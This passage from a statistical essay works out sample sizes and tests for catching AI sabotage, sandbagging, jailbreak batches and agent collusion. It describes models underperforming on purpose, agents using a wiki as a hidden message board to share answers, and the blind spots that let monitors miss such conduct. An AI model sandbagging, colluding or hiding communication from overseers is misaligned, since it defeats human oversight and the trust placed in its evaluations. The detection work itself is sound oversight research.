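| 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Donoho and Jin describe where detection becomes possible in very large samples. They write the share of bad transcripts as ε = N^(−β) and the shift as d = √(2r ln N), so a larger β means rarer misbehavior and a larger r means a clearer signal. When β is between 1/2 and 1, detection is possible if r is above

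- β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for larger β

Below this boundary, every test fails, even one that uses the exact values of ε and d. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without requiring either value. When β is below 3/4, which in a million transcripts means more than about 32 bad ones, higher criticism can detect some mixtures that a test based on the highest score would miss. With fewer bad transcripts, the highest score alone does as well in theory.

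The boundary is a limit as N grows, and real samples need a stronger signal. For 100 bad transcripts in a million, β is 2/3 and the boundary is at r = 1/6, or d = 2.1, compared with 3.2 in the table. Donoho and Jin warn that the samples needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one case on the detectable side, with r = 0.05 and β = 1/2, the expected excess was 1.6 standard deviations for a million observations and only 2.3 for ten billion.

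A manager who detects sabotage this way can still look for individual cases. In the simulated mixture, about 147 transcripts would fall below the 0.01% threshold, and 47 of them would be bad. Reading all 147 would be worthwhile if a reviewer could recognise sabotage by reading closely. If reading reveals no more than the monitor's score did, the manager can act only on the agent as a whole, for example by restricting its access or recording more of what it does.

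### Comparing a batch with clean traffic

All of these methods need a monitor whose scores rise for the kind of misbehavior being looked for. A two-sample test can work without such a monitor by comparing a batch of new data with a clean reference set to check whether both could have come from the same distribution.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies this idea to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Attackers can adjust a jailbreak until it passes filters that check one prompt at a time, but a batch containing many attacks may still look different from ordinary traffic. The test compares the model's internal activity on the batch with its activity on ordinary prompts, and it needs no examples of attacks. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly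 better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the patterns of activity that led to the detection, and these divided the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests wrapped in other text.

The power of such a test depends on what share of the batch is unusual. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that searches for small regions where a batch contains more or fewer examples than the reference. The researchers calibrated it on 300 clean batches to set a 5% false-positive rate. In samples of 1,000 lines associated with Dante's *Divine Comedy*, it had almost full power when 5% of the lines were AI-generated, at least five times the power of the other methods they tried. With images, it detected unusual pictures 46% of the time when they made up 1% of the sample.

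*USAD* (2026) tested batches of images that included some altered to fool a classifier. When 10% were altered, power rose from 65% for batches of 50 to 96% for batches of 1,000. When only 1% or 2% were altered, every method tested had limited power. The reference set had only 100 clean images, which limits how much a larger batch can help.

These shares are far above a misbehavior rate of one in 1,000, and none of the experiments involved agents sabotaging their work. A two-sample test also responds to harmless changes, such as new users or a different mix of tasks. The manager can reduce the alarms these changes cause by matching the reference set to current use, but people still have to find the cause of each alarm.

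### When transcripts are related

Related transcripts reduce the effective sample size by an amount that a developer can calculate. Suppose the developer runs an agent m times on each of several scenarios, and any two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ. If each result has a variance of σ², the sum of m results has a variance of

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, and the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by it. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios, so running each one 40 times would produce 1,000 runs. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 39 × 0.2, or 8.8, and the effective sample size would be only about 114.

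| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 114 |
| 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 124 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 25 scenarios and a within-scenario correlation (ρ) of 0.2, no number of runs can raise the effective sample size above 25/0.2, or 125. Adding new scenarios therefore helps much more than repeating runs. For example, if an agent always cheats on one of the 25 scenarios and never on the others, ρ is 1, and 1,000 runs provide no more information about untested scenarios than one run of each scenario would.

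The design effect applies when the developer wants to draw conclusions about scenarios beyond those in the test. If the developer only wants to know how often the agent cheats on these 25 scenarios, differences between scenarios are not a source of error, and repeated runs do make the estimate more precise.

Ignoring correlation also causes false alarms. With a design effect of 8.8, the true standard deviation is about three times what the manager assumes, so a test with a nominal 5% significance level raises a false alarm about 29% of the time. Even weak correlation matters when the groups are large. If innocent transcripts come in groups of 100 from the same codebase, with a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.99. Detecting a 1% rate with d = 1 then requires about 123,000 transcripts instead of 62,000.

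Splitting a long response into pieces doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues treat separate queries as independent, but not the symbols within one response, because each symbol depends on those before it. They also note that repeating a query adds no evidence if the model always chooses its most likely next token, since it will give the same answer every time.

### Several monitors built on one model

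The same formula gives the benefit of averaging several monitors' scores for each transcript. Suppose five monitors are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible if they are the same model with different prompts. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8, or 4.2, so the five monitors are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The number of transcripts needed falls only from 62,000 to about 52,000. If the correlation were 0.2, it would fall to about 22,000.

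Running one monitor repeatedly averages out its random errors, but not a misunderstanding that recurs every time. If the underlying model doesn't recognise a certain kind of sabotage, every monitor built on it will probably miss it. People's blind spots may overlap less, which would help explain why Shenoy and colleagues' auditors found more flaws when their reports were combined. A manager can measure the correlation between monitors' errors by comparing their scores on transcripts known to be innocent, but should measure it separately on known sabotage, since monitors that disagree about harmless code may still miss the same attacks.

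### Screening many models and behaviors

Developers and regulators often test many models for many kinds of misbehavior. Suppose a regulator screens 20 models for ten behaviors each, and five of the 200 combinations are real problems. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, the regulator should expect four correct alarms and about ten false ones, so around 70% of the alarms would be wrong.

To keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, the Bonferroni rule requires each p-value to be below 5%/200, or 0.025%. This stricter threshold lowers power, so the regulator needs about 187,000 transcripts per model instead of 62,000 to keep 80% power when averaging scores with d = 1 and ε = 1%.

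A regulator who wants a list of models to investigate can accept a few mistakes on it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and sets a limit of 5% × k/200 for the one at rank k. It then raises an alarm for every test up to the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit. The table uses invented p-values.

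| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| 2 | 0.020% | 0.025% | 0.050% |
| 3 | 0.040% | 0.025% | 0.075% |
| 4 | 0.090% | 0.025% | 0.100% |
| 5 | 0.110% | 0.025% | 0.125% |
| 6 | 0.400% | 0.025% | 0.150% |

Bonferroni raises two alarms. Benjamini–Hochberg raises five if the remaining p-values are also above their limits. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. For other kinds of dependence, a safer version of the method divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200, or about 5.9, which would leave one alarm in this example.

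The regulator could also apply false-discovery control to individual transcripts, but it is much less useful for finding faint cases. In the mixture of a million scores with 1,000 bad ones, a list with only 5% innocent transcripts would usually be empty. Donoho and Jin show that false-discovery control has the same detection boundary as looking at the highest score, so it can miss mixtures that higher criticism would detect.

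With either correction, the regulator must count every test it ran, including those for behaviors it later dropped from the report. It can then retest the five flagged combinations on fresh transcripts. With only five tests, the Bonferroni significance level is 1% for each, and about 100,000 new transcripts per combination give 80% power.

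## Testing whether a model is underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to count than other misbehavior, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. Suppose a developer will restrict a model if it scores 70% or more on a test of hazardous knowledge, and the model scores 60%. The model may be unable to do better, or it may be able to score 80% but be aiming for 60%. If its answers would look the same in both cases, asking ten times as many questions would measure its score more precisely but wouldn't show whether it was sandbagging.

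Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals that it is underperforming on purpose, as it did in much of the sandbagging in MALT. Otherwise, the developer needs a second measurement that would come out differently for a model that is sandbagging than for one that lacks the ability. The developer can check whether the model scores worse than random guessing, whether its score changes with the stated consequences of its score, or whether its mistakes form a pattern that ignorance wouldn't produce.

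### Scoring worse than chance

Neuropsychologists use below-chance scores to catch people who fake memory loss or other impairments, for example to win compensation. In a forced-choice test, examinees must pick an answer even when they don't know it. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of the two-option questions right, so an examinee who scores far below half must have recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

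*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case. In each trial, a patient had to memorise a five-digit number and pick it out from two options after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. There were 24 trials at each delay. A five-year-old beat chance at every delay, but the patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays. In 24 trials, a guesser gets seven or fewer right only 3% of the time.

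To apply this to a language model, let c be the accuracy expected from guessing and a the model's actual accuracy. The number of independent questions needed is about

n = [z_α√(c(1 − c)) + z_β√(a(1 − a))]² / (c − a)²

With four answer options, chance accuracy c is 25%. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting that a model with 15% accuracy scores below chance takes (0.712 + 0.301)²/0.01, or about 100 questions.

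| Model's accuracy | Questions needed at a 5% level | Questions needed at a 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 110 |
| 15% | 100 | 270 |
| 20% | 440 | 1,120 |
| 23% | 2,800 | 7,200 |
| 25% or more | no number is enough | no number is enough |

In a test of 100 questions, the developer would flag a model that answered 17 or fewer correctly. A model guessing at random scores that low 3.8% of the time, and a model with 15% accuracy does so 76% of the time.

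Questions with fewer options work better because scores have more room to fall below chance. If a model gets half as many questions right as it would by guessing, detecting this takes about 23 questions with two options, 63 with four, or 180 with ten.

A test for below-chance performance must use the probability that a guesser would get the observed score or lower. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) gives thresholds for hearing tests based on the probability of the exact score alone. Under that rule, 20 correct answers on 100 four-option questions would count as significantly below chance, but a guesser gets 20 or fewer right 15% of the time.

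Neuropsychologists Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for accepting even more false alarms by raising the significance level from 5% to 20%. At that level, about 44 four-option questions would be enough to detect a model with 15% accuracy. But a test that flags random guessers 20% of the time can't have a likelihood ratio above 5, so a positive result could raise a 1% probability of sandbagging to only about 5%.

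### Why sandbaggers rarely score that low

Below-chance tests miss many people who are faking an impairment. According to Orthey and colleagues, the tests caught 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies and cleared about 95% of genuine cases. Around 40% of people told to fake an impairment choose wrong answers on purpose, but 45% to 50% mix right and wrong answers so that they appear to be guessing.

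Using several tests helps because a below-chance score is more likely on at least one of them than on a single test. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) found this in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, which compared three tests on 1,032 people, most of whom reported brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. On two of the tests, sections that only seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. A developer who uses several tests must correct the significance level for the number of tests.

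Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the method on three small open models. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects after being told to underperform on purpose. Accuracy was not significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest was 15.6%. Correcting for 12 comparisons made the test so strict that it had only about an even chance of detecting an accuracy of 6%, but no model scored close to that.

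Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, complied, but largely by choosing options E and F, which made up 58% of its answers. Always choosing the same letter is right about as often as guessing, so this lowers a score towards chance but not below it.

The models didn't score below chance when told to underperform, even though Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers. When the instruction was to pick the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics, and Phi's fell to 3% in two subjects.

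A below-chance score doesn't prove sandbagging either. If an answer key is off by one letter throughout, a strong model will score close to zero. Cacioli also notes that a model may exploit the structure of the options or have a fault in how it generates answers. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* likewise separates detecting an invalid result from concluding that someone faked it. The second requires evidence of an external incentive and should draw on several sources of information.

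### Changing the stated consequences

A below-chance test can't detect a model that could score 80% but deliberately scores 60%. The developer can instead compare the model's scores with and without a reason to underperform, as OpenAI does with its warning about deployment.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses this design. In one condition, the prompt contains only a data-analysis task. In the other, a note presents the task as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation and warns that models scoring too high will undergo a procedure that significantly impairs their abilities. A drop in the score shows that the model tends to sandbag, even though its true ability may be unknown. The drop doesn't show that the model sandbagged on any earlier test.

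Smaller drops in score take more questions to detect. Under the formula for comparing two misbehavior rates, distinguishing a score of 70% from 60% takes about 280 questions per condition, and distinguishing 70% from 68% takes about 6,600.

Asking the same questions in both conditions usually reduces these numbers, because some questions are much harder than others. With separate sets, one condition may happen to get more of the hard ones. With the same set, any question that the model gets right both times or wrong both times cancels out. Let b be the share that it gets right only in the plain condition and c the share that it gets right only after the warning. The drop is b − c, and the number of questions needed is about

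n = [z_α√(b + c) + z_β√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If b is 13% and c is 3%, the score drops by 10 points, and detecting the drop takes about 97 questions. The table assumes in every case that 16% of answers change between right and wrong.

| Scores in the two conditions | Separate questions, per condition | Same questions in both |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 280 | 97 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,080 | 390 |
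| 70% and 68% | 6,600 | 2,470 |

The reduction in sample size depends on how consistently the model answers across the two conditions. If its answers in the two conditions were unrelated, 46% of those in the first row would change, and the required sample size would go back up to about 280.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, uses only the answers that change. Its p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least as uneven. Suppose a model's score drops by 10 points on 100 questions. If 13 answers changed from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, the two-sided p-value is 2%. If 25 changed from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the p-value is 15%, so the same drop could easily be chance.

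Small tests can miss large effects. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle authorisation, applies McNemar's test to 45 scenarios per comparison. At a two-sided 5% level, the smallest difference that can reach significance is 13 percentage points, which is six results changing in one direction and none in the other.

### How far harmless wording moves a score

The sample sizes so far assume that an honest model would score exactly the same in both conditions. But a warning also makes the prompt longer and changes its tone, which can affect scores even when the model isn't trying to underperform. Even reordering the answer options changed models' performance by 13% or more in earlier work that Cacioli cites, though the three small models in Cacioli's research program scored almost the same after a simple rotation of the options.

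Suppose harmless rewording moves a model's score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference in score between two wordings then has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points. A developer who compares one warning with one plain prompt on 6,600 questions each, and tests for any drop at all, will wrongly conclude about 33% of the time that a model is underperforming on purpose when it isn't. Adding questions makes this worse because the test then detects smaller effects of wording, and the false-alarm rate approaches 50%.

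The developer should test whether the drop in score under the warning is larger than harmless rewording would produce. With one wording of the warning and one of the plain prompt, only a drop of more than about 4.7 points would be significant at the 5% level, no matter how many questions the model answers. Detecting a 2-point drop with 80% power would take about 13 wordings of each, even with unlimited questions per wording.

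A closely matched control also helps. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024), Mistral Large received a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well on mathematics questions. In the control condition, the note said it would not be deployed if it did badly. Both notes mention deployment and high stakes, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the incentive.

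### Adding noise to the model

Early research on sandbagging mostly showed that it was possible. In 2024, *AI Sandbagging*, by van der Weij and colleagues, found that prompting or further training could make language models underperform on chosen tests while maintaining their general performance. Tice and colleagues then looked for a way to detect sandbagging without knowing how well the model should score.

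One method adds random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Noise normally makes a model worse. But if a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, a little noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability, so the score rises. Researchers using this method drew five sets of noise for each test, increased the strength of each in 100 small steps, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

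Because this ratio uses the best of about 500 noisy copies, an honest model's ratio will often be above 1 by luck. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models, depending on the model and test, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. A classifier using only this ratio was 96% accurate on models that weren't in its training data. Mistral Large got 20 of 30 mathematics questions right when given the note that discouraged high scores, and two noisy copies got all 30 right.

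Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, that adding noise was unreliable and worked less well on models trained to sandbag than on models told to. Most of Tice and colleagues' examples were models that had been told to sandbag. Adding noise also requires permission to modify the model's weights.

### Patterns in the answers

A sandbagging model has to choose which questions to get wrong and which wrong answers to give, and these choices may differ from an honest model's mistakes. Llama-3-8B, for example, favored E and F, but the pilot did not establish whether the cause was the letters themselves or something about the options that happened to appear there.

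In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) instructed three models to underperform on 2,000 multiple-choice questions and rotated the order of the answer options. Only Llama-3-8B complied, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% after the rotation, although the content of every option had moved. With rotated options, it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and only 4% of the time when it was at A.

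A pattern this strong takes few questions to detect. The chi-squared test, the usual test for uneven choices, adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. If honest answers are spread evenly over ten options, the number of questions needed for 80% power at a 5% significance level depends on how often the model gives its most common answer.

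| Share of answers at the favorite option | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | fewer than 20 |
| 20% | about 140 |
| 15% | about 560 |

An honest model's answers may not be evenly spread, though. In the pilot, Phi-3.5-mini chose J for 18.8% of questions without being told to underperform. A test against an even spread would probably flag this honest model after about 180 questions. The developer needs to compare the suspected answers with the same model's answers under ordinary prompts, preferably including stressful ones, because Cacioli doesn't know how often other kinds of pressure cause the same clustering.

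The study's planned test on individual questions was also inconclusive. Cacioli had expected the model to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37%. The overall distribution of letters hardly changed, but the model answered E on different questions. The evidence therefore comes from supporting analyses of one small model that followed an explicit instruction. A model that picks plausible wrong answers wherever they appear would not cluster its answers on one letter.

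People who fake impairments also leave patterns in their answers. People trying to look random switch between right and wrong answers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a real guesser. Orthey and colleagues asked 73 students to fake red-green color blindness over 100 trials. On the standard version of the test, the number of correct answers barely separated fakers from guessers (AUROC 0.53, where 0.5 is chance), while the number of switches did better (0.69). When the researchers varied how faint the colors were, switches became less informative, but some students chose right or wrong answers according to how hard each trial looked, even though a color-blind person would be guessing on all of them. Testing for this pattern caught 28% of the students at a 5% false-positive rate.

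Question difficulty may also help detect deliberate underperformance in language models. Suppose a model can answer 70% of all questions and 98% of the easiest ones, but deliberately gives wrong answers to one in seven of the questions it could get right. Its scores fall to 60% overall and 84% on the easy questions. If an honest model that scores 60% overall would get 95% of the easy questions right, about 37 easy questions are enough to tell the two apart. But a model that deliberately missed only the hardest questions it could answer would look like the honest model.

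### When sandbagging and inability look the same

The order of a model's scores can also be informative. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent that takes 50 tests of dangerous ability. Each response scores from 0 (totally safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). If the total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut the agent down. Otherwise, they release it to act freely for some number of steps.

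In this simulation, a dangerous agent's best strategy is often to act dangerously at first, then hold back as its total approaches the threshold. An incapable agent produces mostly safe responses from the start. The researchers used the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence of scores to tell the two apart.

Making sandbagging the null hypothesis reverses the usual meaning of the error rates. The significance level is then the chance of clearing a model that is sandbagging, and the power is the chance of clearing one that really is incapable. This suits a developer who considers missed sandbagging the worse mistake.

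The test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly with a lenient threshold of 500 points, but it was almost useless with a threshold of 100 points and 100 free steps after release. The results differ because the agent's most dangerous action is strong evidence of sandbagging. Each use adds an average of 3.6 to the log-likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of sandbagging by about 38. Under a strict threshold, the agent has to choose the safest action almost every time, just as the incapable agent does, and those choices provide no evidence.

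Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping agents from knowing how strict a test is or how much freedom they would get afterward. Their test also requires the evaluator to know the agent's strategy and the probability of every outcome. No evaluator has this information about a real language model, and the researchers acknowledge that an advanced agent might change its strategy to avoid the test.

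### How often auditors get it right

Taylor and colleagues, mostly at UK AISI, measured how well people could detect sandbagging using a range of methods. One team built five models, three normal and two sandbagging, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It flagged one of them, along with all three normal models. The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it flagged the other sandbagging model but missed the first, and it still flagged two of the normal models.

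The sample size here is the number of models, not the number of questions they answered. Detecting one of two sandbagging models gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 1% to 99% for the detection rate. Wrongly flagging two of three models that aren't sandbagging gives an interval of 9% to 99% for the false-positive rate. Asking each model more questions wouldn't narrow either interval. Measuring a detection rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 different sandbagging models, and preferably many teams of auditors. Taylor and colleagues built only ten models, including five for a practice game, and say they can't estimate error rates from them.

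Error rates measured on one set of models need not hold for models trained against the detector.

### What a negative result licenses

A negative result is weak evidence against sandbagging if the test was unlikely to detect it. If a below-chance test worked as well on models as it does on people, catching 40% to 60% of those who sandbag and clearing 95% of those who don't, a pass would lower a 10% probability of sandbagging to between 4% and 7%. For models like those in Cacioli's pilot, which never scored below chance when told to underperform, a pass would leave the probability almost unchanged.

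Comparing two conditions is more useful because the developer can calculate the largest drop in score consistent with the data. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions with and without a warning, 16% of its answers change, and the two scores are equal. The standard error of the difference is √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 points, so the 95% upper bound on the drop is 2.1 points. If harmless rewording adds the 2.8 points of variation from the earlier example, the bound rises to 5.1 points. With 280 separate questions per condition, the bound would be 6.4 points even without the effect of wording.

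This bound applies only to the warning the developer tested. A model might respond to a different incentive, or underperform equally in both conditions because it recognises that both are tests. Equal scores therefore don't show that a model has reached the limit of its ability.

The developer can still use the bound as a safety margin. If a model scores 60% with the warning and the bound is 5.1 points, it would probably score no higher than about 65% without the warning, which is below the 70% at which the developer would restrict it. If the model scores 67% with the warning, it could score as high as 72% without the warning, so passing the sandbagging test isn't enough to clear the model.

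## Testing whether agents are colluding

Collusion involves at least two agents, so detecting it may require comparing their transcripts. Suppose one coding agent writes changes and another reviews them. 5% of the changes contain a flaw that the tests miss, and the reviewer skips the detailed check on 5% of changes. If the skipped checks are unrelated to the flaws, 0.25% of changes are both flawed and unchecked. If the reviewer skips the check exactly when there is a flaw, 5% are. Each agent has the same error rate in both cases, so an overseer who studies the agents separately might not notice anything unusual.

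Comparing the transcripts in pairs quickly distinguishes coordinated lapses from unrelated ones. The overseer could check 100 changes and raise the alarm if the lapses coincide at least twice. This rule would raise a false alarm 2.6% of the time if the lapses were unrelated, and would detect perfectly coordinated lapses 96% of the time. Agents that coordinate only occasionally are much harder to catch.

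### Correlation between two agents

The correlation r between two agents' choices measures how closely they are linked. If each agent approves half of all proposals, a correlation of 0.1 means that they agree on 55% of them instead of 50%. The number of paired decisions needed to detect a correlation of r is about

n = 3 + (z_α + z_β)² / w², where w = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For small correlations, w is almost the same as r. With r = 0.1, a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, n is 6.18/0.01007 + 3, or about 620.

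The formula works best when both choices are common. If each agent takes a suspicious action only 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 raises the share of paired decisions in which both do so from 0.25% to about 0.73%. Detecting that increase takes about 1,250 paired decisions, because even colluding agents rarely act together.

An overseer of 50 agents may not know which two to compare. There are 50 × 49/2, or 1,225, possible pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about 61 of them even if none were colluding. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.004% per pair, which raises z_α from 1.645 to 3.94 and the number of decisions needed to about 2,270.

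| Correlation | Decisions needed for one pair | Decisions per pair when screening 1,225 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,470 | 9,130 |
| 0.1 | 620 | 2,270 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 560 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 240 |

If all 50 agents vote on the same proposals, 2,270 proposals are enough to test every pair. If the agents work only in pairs, the overseer needs 2,270 decisions from each pair, or about 2.8 million in total.

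### Why copies of a model agree

These calculations assume that agents that aren't colluding are statistically independent, but agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate 529 quantities, many times each and without any communication. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, the formula above would need only about six questions to flag two copies of a model as colluding, even if they had never communicated.

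Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that level, about 17 questions would produce a false accusation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

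When Fortuna and Bertalanič compared answers to the same question within the same run of the experiment, the correlation between copies almost vanished, to between −0.01 and 0.03 for every model. When they accounted for the question but not the run, one model's answers still had a correlation of 0.65, because some runs used a different version of the prompt. An overseer who overlooks a difference like this could mistake the resulting correlation for collusion.

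### Building a better null hypothesis

A permutation test estimates how often agents would act alike for innocent reasons. For the author and reviewer, it has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of coordination, such as the number of changes in which both lapses occur.
2. List the innocent reasons for the lapses to coincide, such as a difficult task or a particular prompt.
3. Among episodes that match on all of these, swap the reviews at random, so that most authors are matched with a reviewer from another episode.
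4. Recalculate the measure, and repeat the shuffle 2,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles that give a result at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 2,001. This is the p-value.

Suppose half the changes involve long files, and the author leaves a flaw in 9% of these and the reviewer skips the check on 9%. On short files, both rates are 1%. Each agent's overall rate is still 5%, so if the two were independent, we would expect 25 coincidences in 10,000 changes. But the difficulty of long files would produce about 41 without collusion, enough to cause a false alarm in a test of independence. Shuffling reviews only among files of similar length also gives an average of about 41, so this count would not be unusual in the permutation test.

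The test needs several episodes that match on every listed factor. If every task and prompt is unique, the overseer has nothing to swap and must run some tasks again.

Honest discussion also makes teammates' answers more alike. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within teams by 93%, though the answers hardly became more accurate. A permutation test on the final answers would probably detect this similarity but wouldn't show whether the discussion was legitimate. The overseer can test choices made before the discussion, or compare the team with honest teams that had the same opportunity to talk.

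A permutation test can also miss coordination. Two copies might both sabotage their work whenever a prompt names a certain company, without communicating. Shuffling among episodes with that prompt would leave the pattern intact, so the test would miss it. Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion excludes this case because it requires direct or indirect communication, but the overseer would still want to find it. Comparing each agent's behavior across prompts would be a better test.

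### The wiki message board

In September 2026, independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board. Fortune (2026) reported that this had gone on for about two months. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models and posted about 18,000 times, often to share answers to timed research questions. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

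*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested the published edit logs for coordination. The analysis paired edits made to the same page within 24 hours and counted the pairs from different agents, then shuffled the agents' names 2,000 times to estimate the count expected by chance. The first version gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination.

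That result was an error, because the code had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before running the test. Suppose agent A edits a page twice and agent B edits it once. The code would keep only the two pairs, out of three, that involve different agents. With the real names, both remaining pairs count as edits by different agents, and shuffling the names can only equal or lower that count. In the full data, all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so no shuffle could exceed the real count. The p-value was 1/2,001, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give, and the same mistake would have produced it even if the agents had ignored each other.

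Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of pairs from different agents equaled the total number of pairs. The corrected test chose pairs without using the names. It also left out a few busy pages, such as the front page, and agents with fewer than five edits. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) came from different agents. This differed significantly from chance (p = 0.001), but in the opposite direction, with pairs from the same agent more common than chance would predict. This was apparently because agents often made several edits to a page in one session.

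The agents were still cooperating. Murtuza found 4,320 edits, 31.6% of the total, that used the language of the message board, such as "relay", "cohort" and the numbers of question rounds. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33. Fifty-three agents also restored pages that the wiki's volunteer moderator had deleted.

The permutation test missed this cooperation partly because it counted only edits, and an agent could use an answer it read on the wiki without editing anything. The test also had little power to detect coordination, because shuffling the names would put different agents in more than 99% of pairs if all 606 agents in the sample had edited equally often. Even perfect cooperation could hardly raise that share, while ordinary editing sessions could easily lower it.

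A better shuffle would keep each agent's editing sessions together, so that the sessions don't hide links between agents. Murtuza suggests a related method that preserves more of the network's structure. A more direct test would check whether agents with access to the wiki gave the answers posted there more often than similar agents without access.

### When the colluding group is unknown

An overseer may suspect that some agents are colluding without knowing how many or which ones. Among n agents, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more. That is 11 groups for four agents, 1,013 for ten, and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

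Rose and colleagues (April 2026, since revised) describe two ways to search the possible groups. A generalized likelihood ratio uses the group that best explains the data. Because the best of many groups will often look suspicious by chance, the overseer has to set a higher alarm threshold, for example by testing honest teams. An averaged likelihood ratio takes a weighted mean of the ratios for every group. If the probabilities are known, this average can also serve as a bet in an e-process.

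Averaging dilutes the evidence against the group that is actually colluding. With four agents and equal weights, a group with a likelihood ratio of 220 contributes 220/11, or 20, to the average. With 50 agents, the same contribution requires a ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁶. Groups that share members with the colluding group also add to the average, so the required ratio may be lower. An overseer who expects only pairs to collude can give all the weight to the 1,225 pairs. This lowers the required ratio to 24,500, but the overseer could then miss larger groups.

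The best test depends on how many agents collude and how clearly each one shows it. Suppose a monitor gives each of 50 agents a suspicion score, and honest agents' scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two simple tests at a 5% significance level.

| Who is colluding | Power using the average score | Power using the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 agents, each scoring 0.7 higher than normal | 80% | 21% |
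| 2 agents, each scoring 4 higher than normal | 30% | 97% |

A method such as higher criticism can do reasonably well in both cases, but a test designed for the actual number of colluders and strength of signal could do better in either. Agents' scores can also share errors. If an unusual task raises every agent's score, the highest may trigger a false alarm. One of Rose and colleagues' detectors avoids this by subtracting the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. It was designed for teams of four with two colluders and is less suitable when the number of colluders is unknown.

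### Card counters and committees

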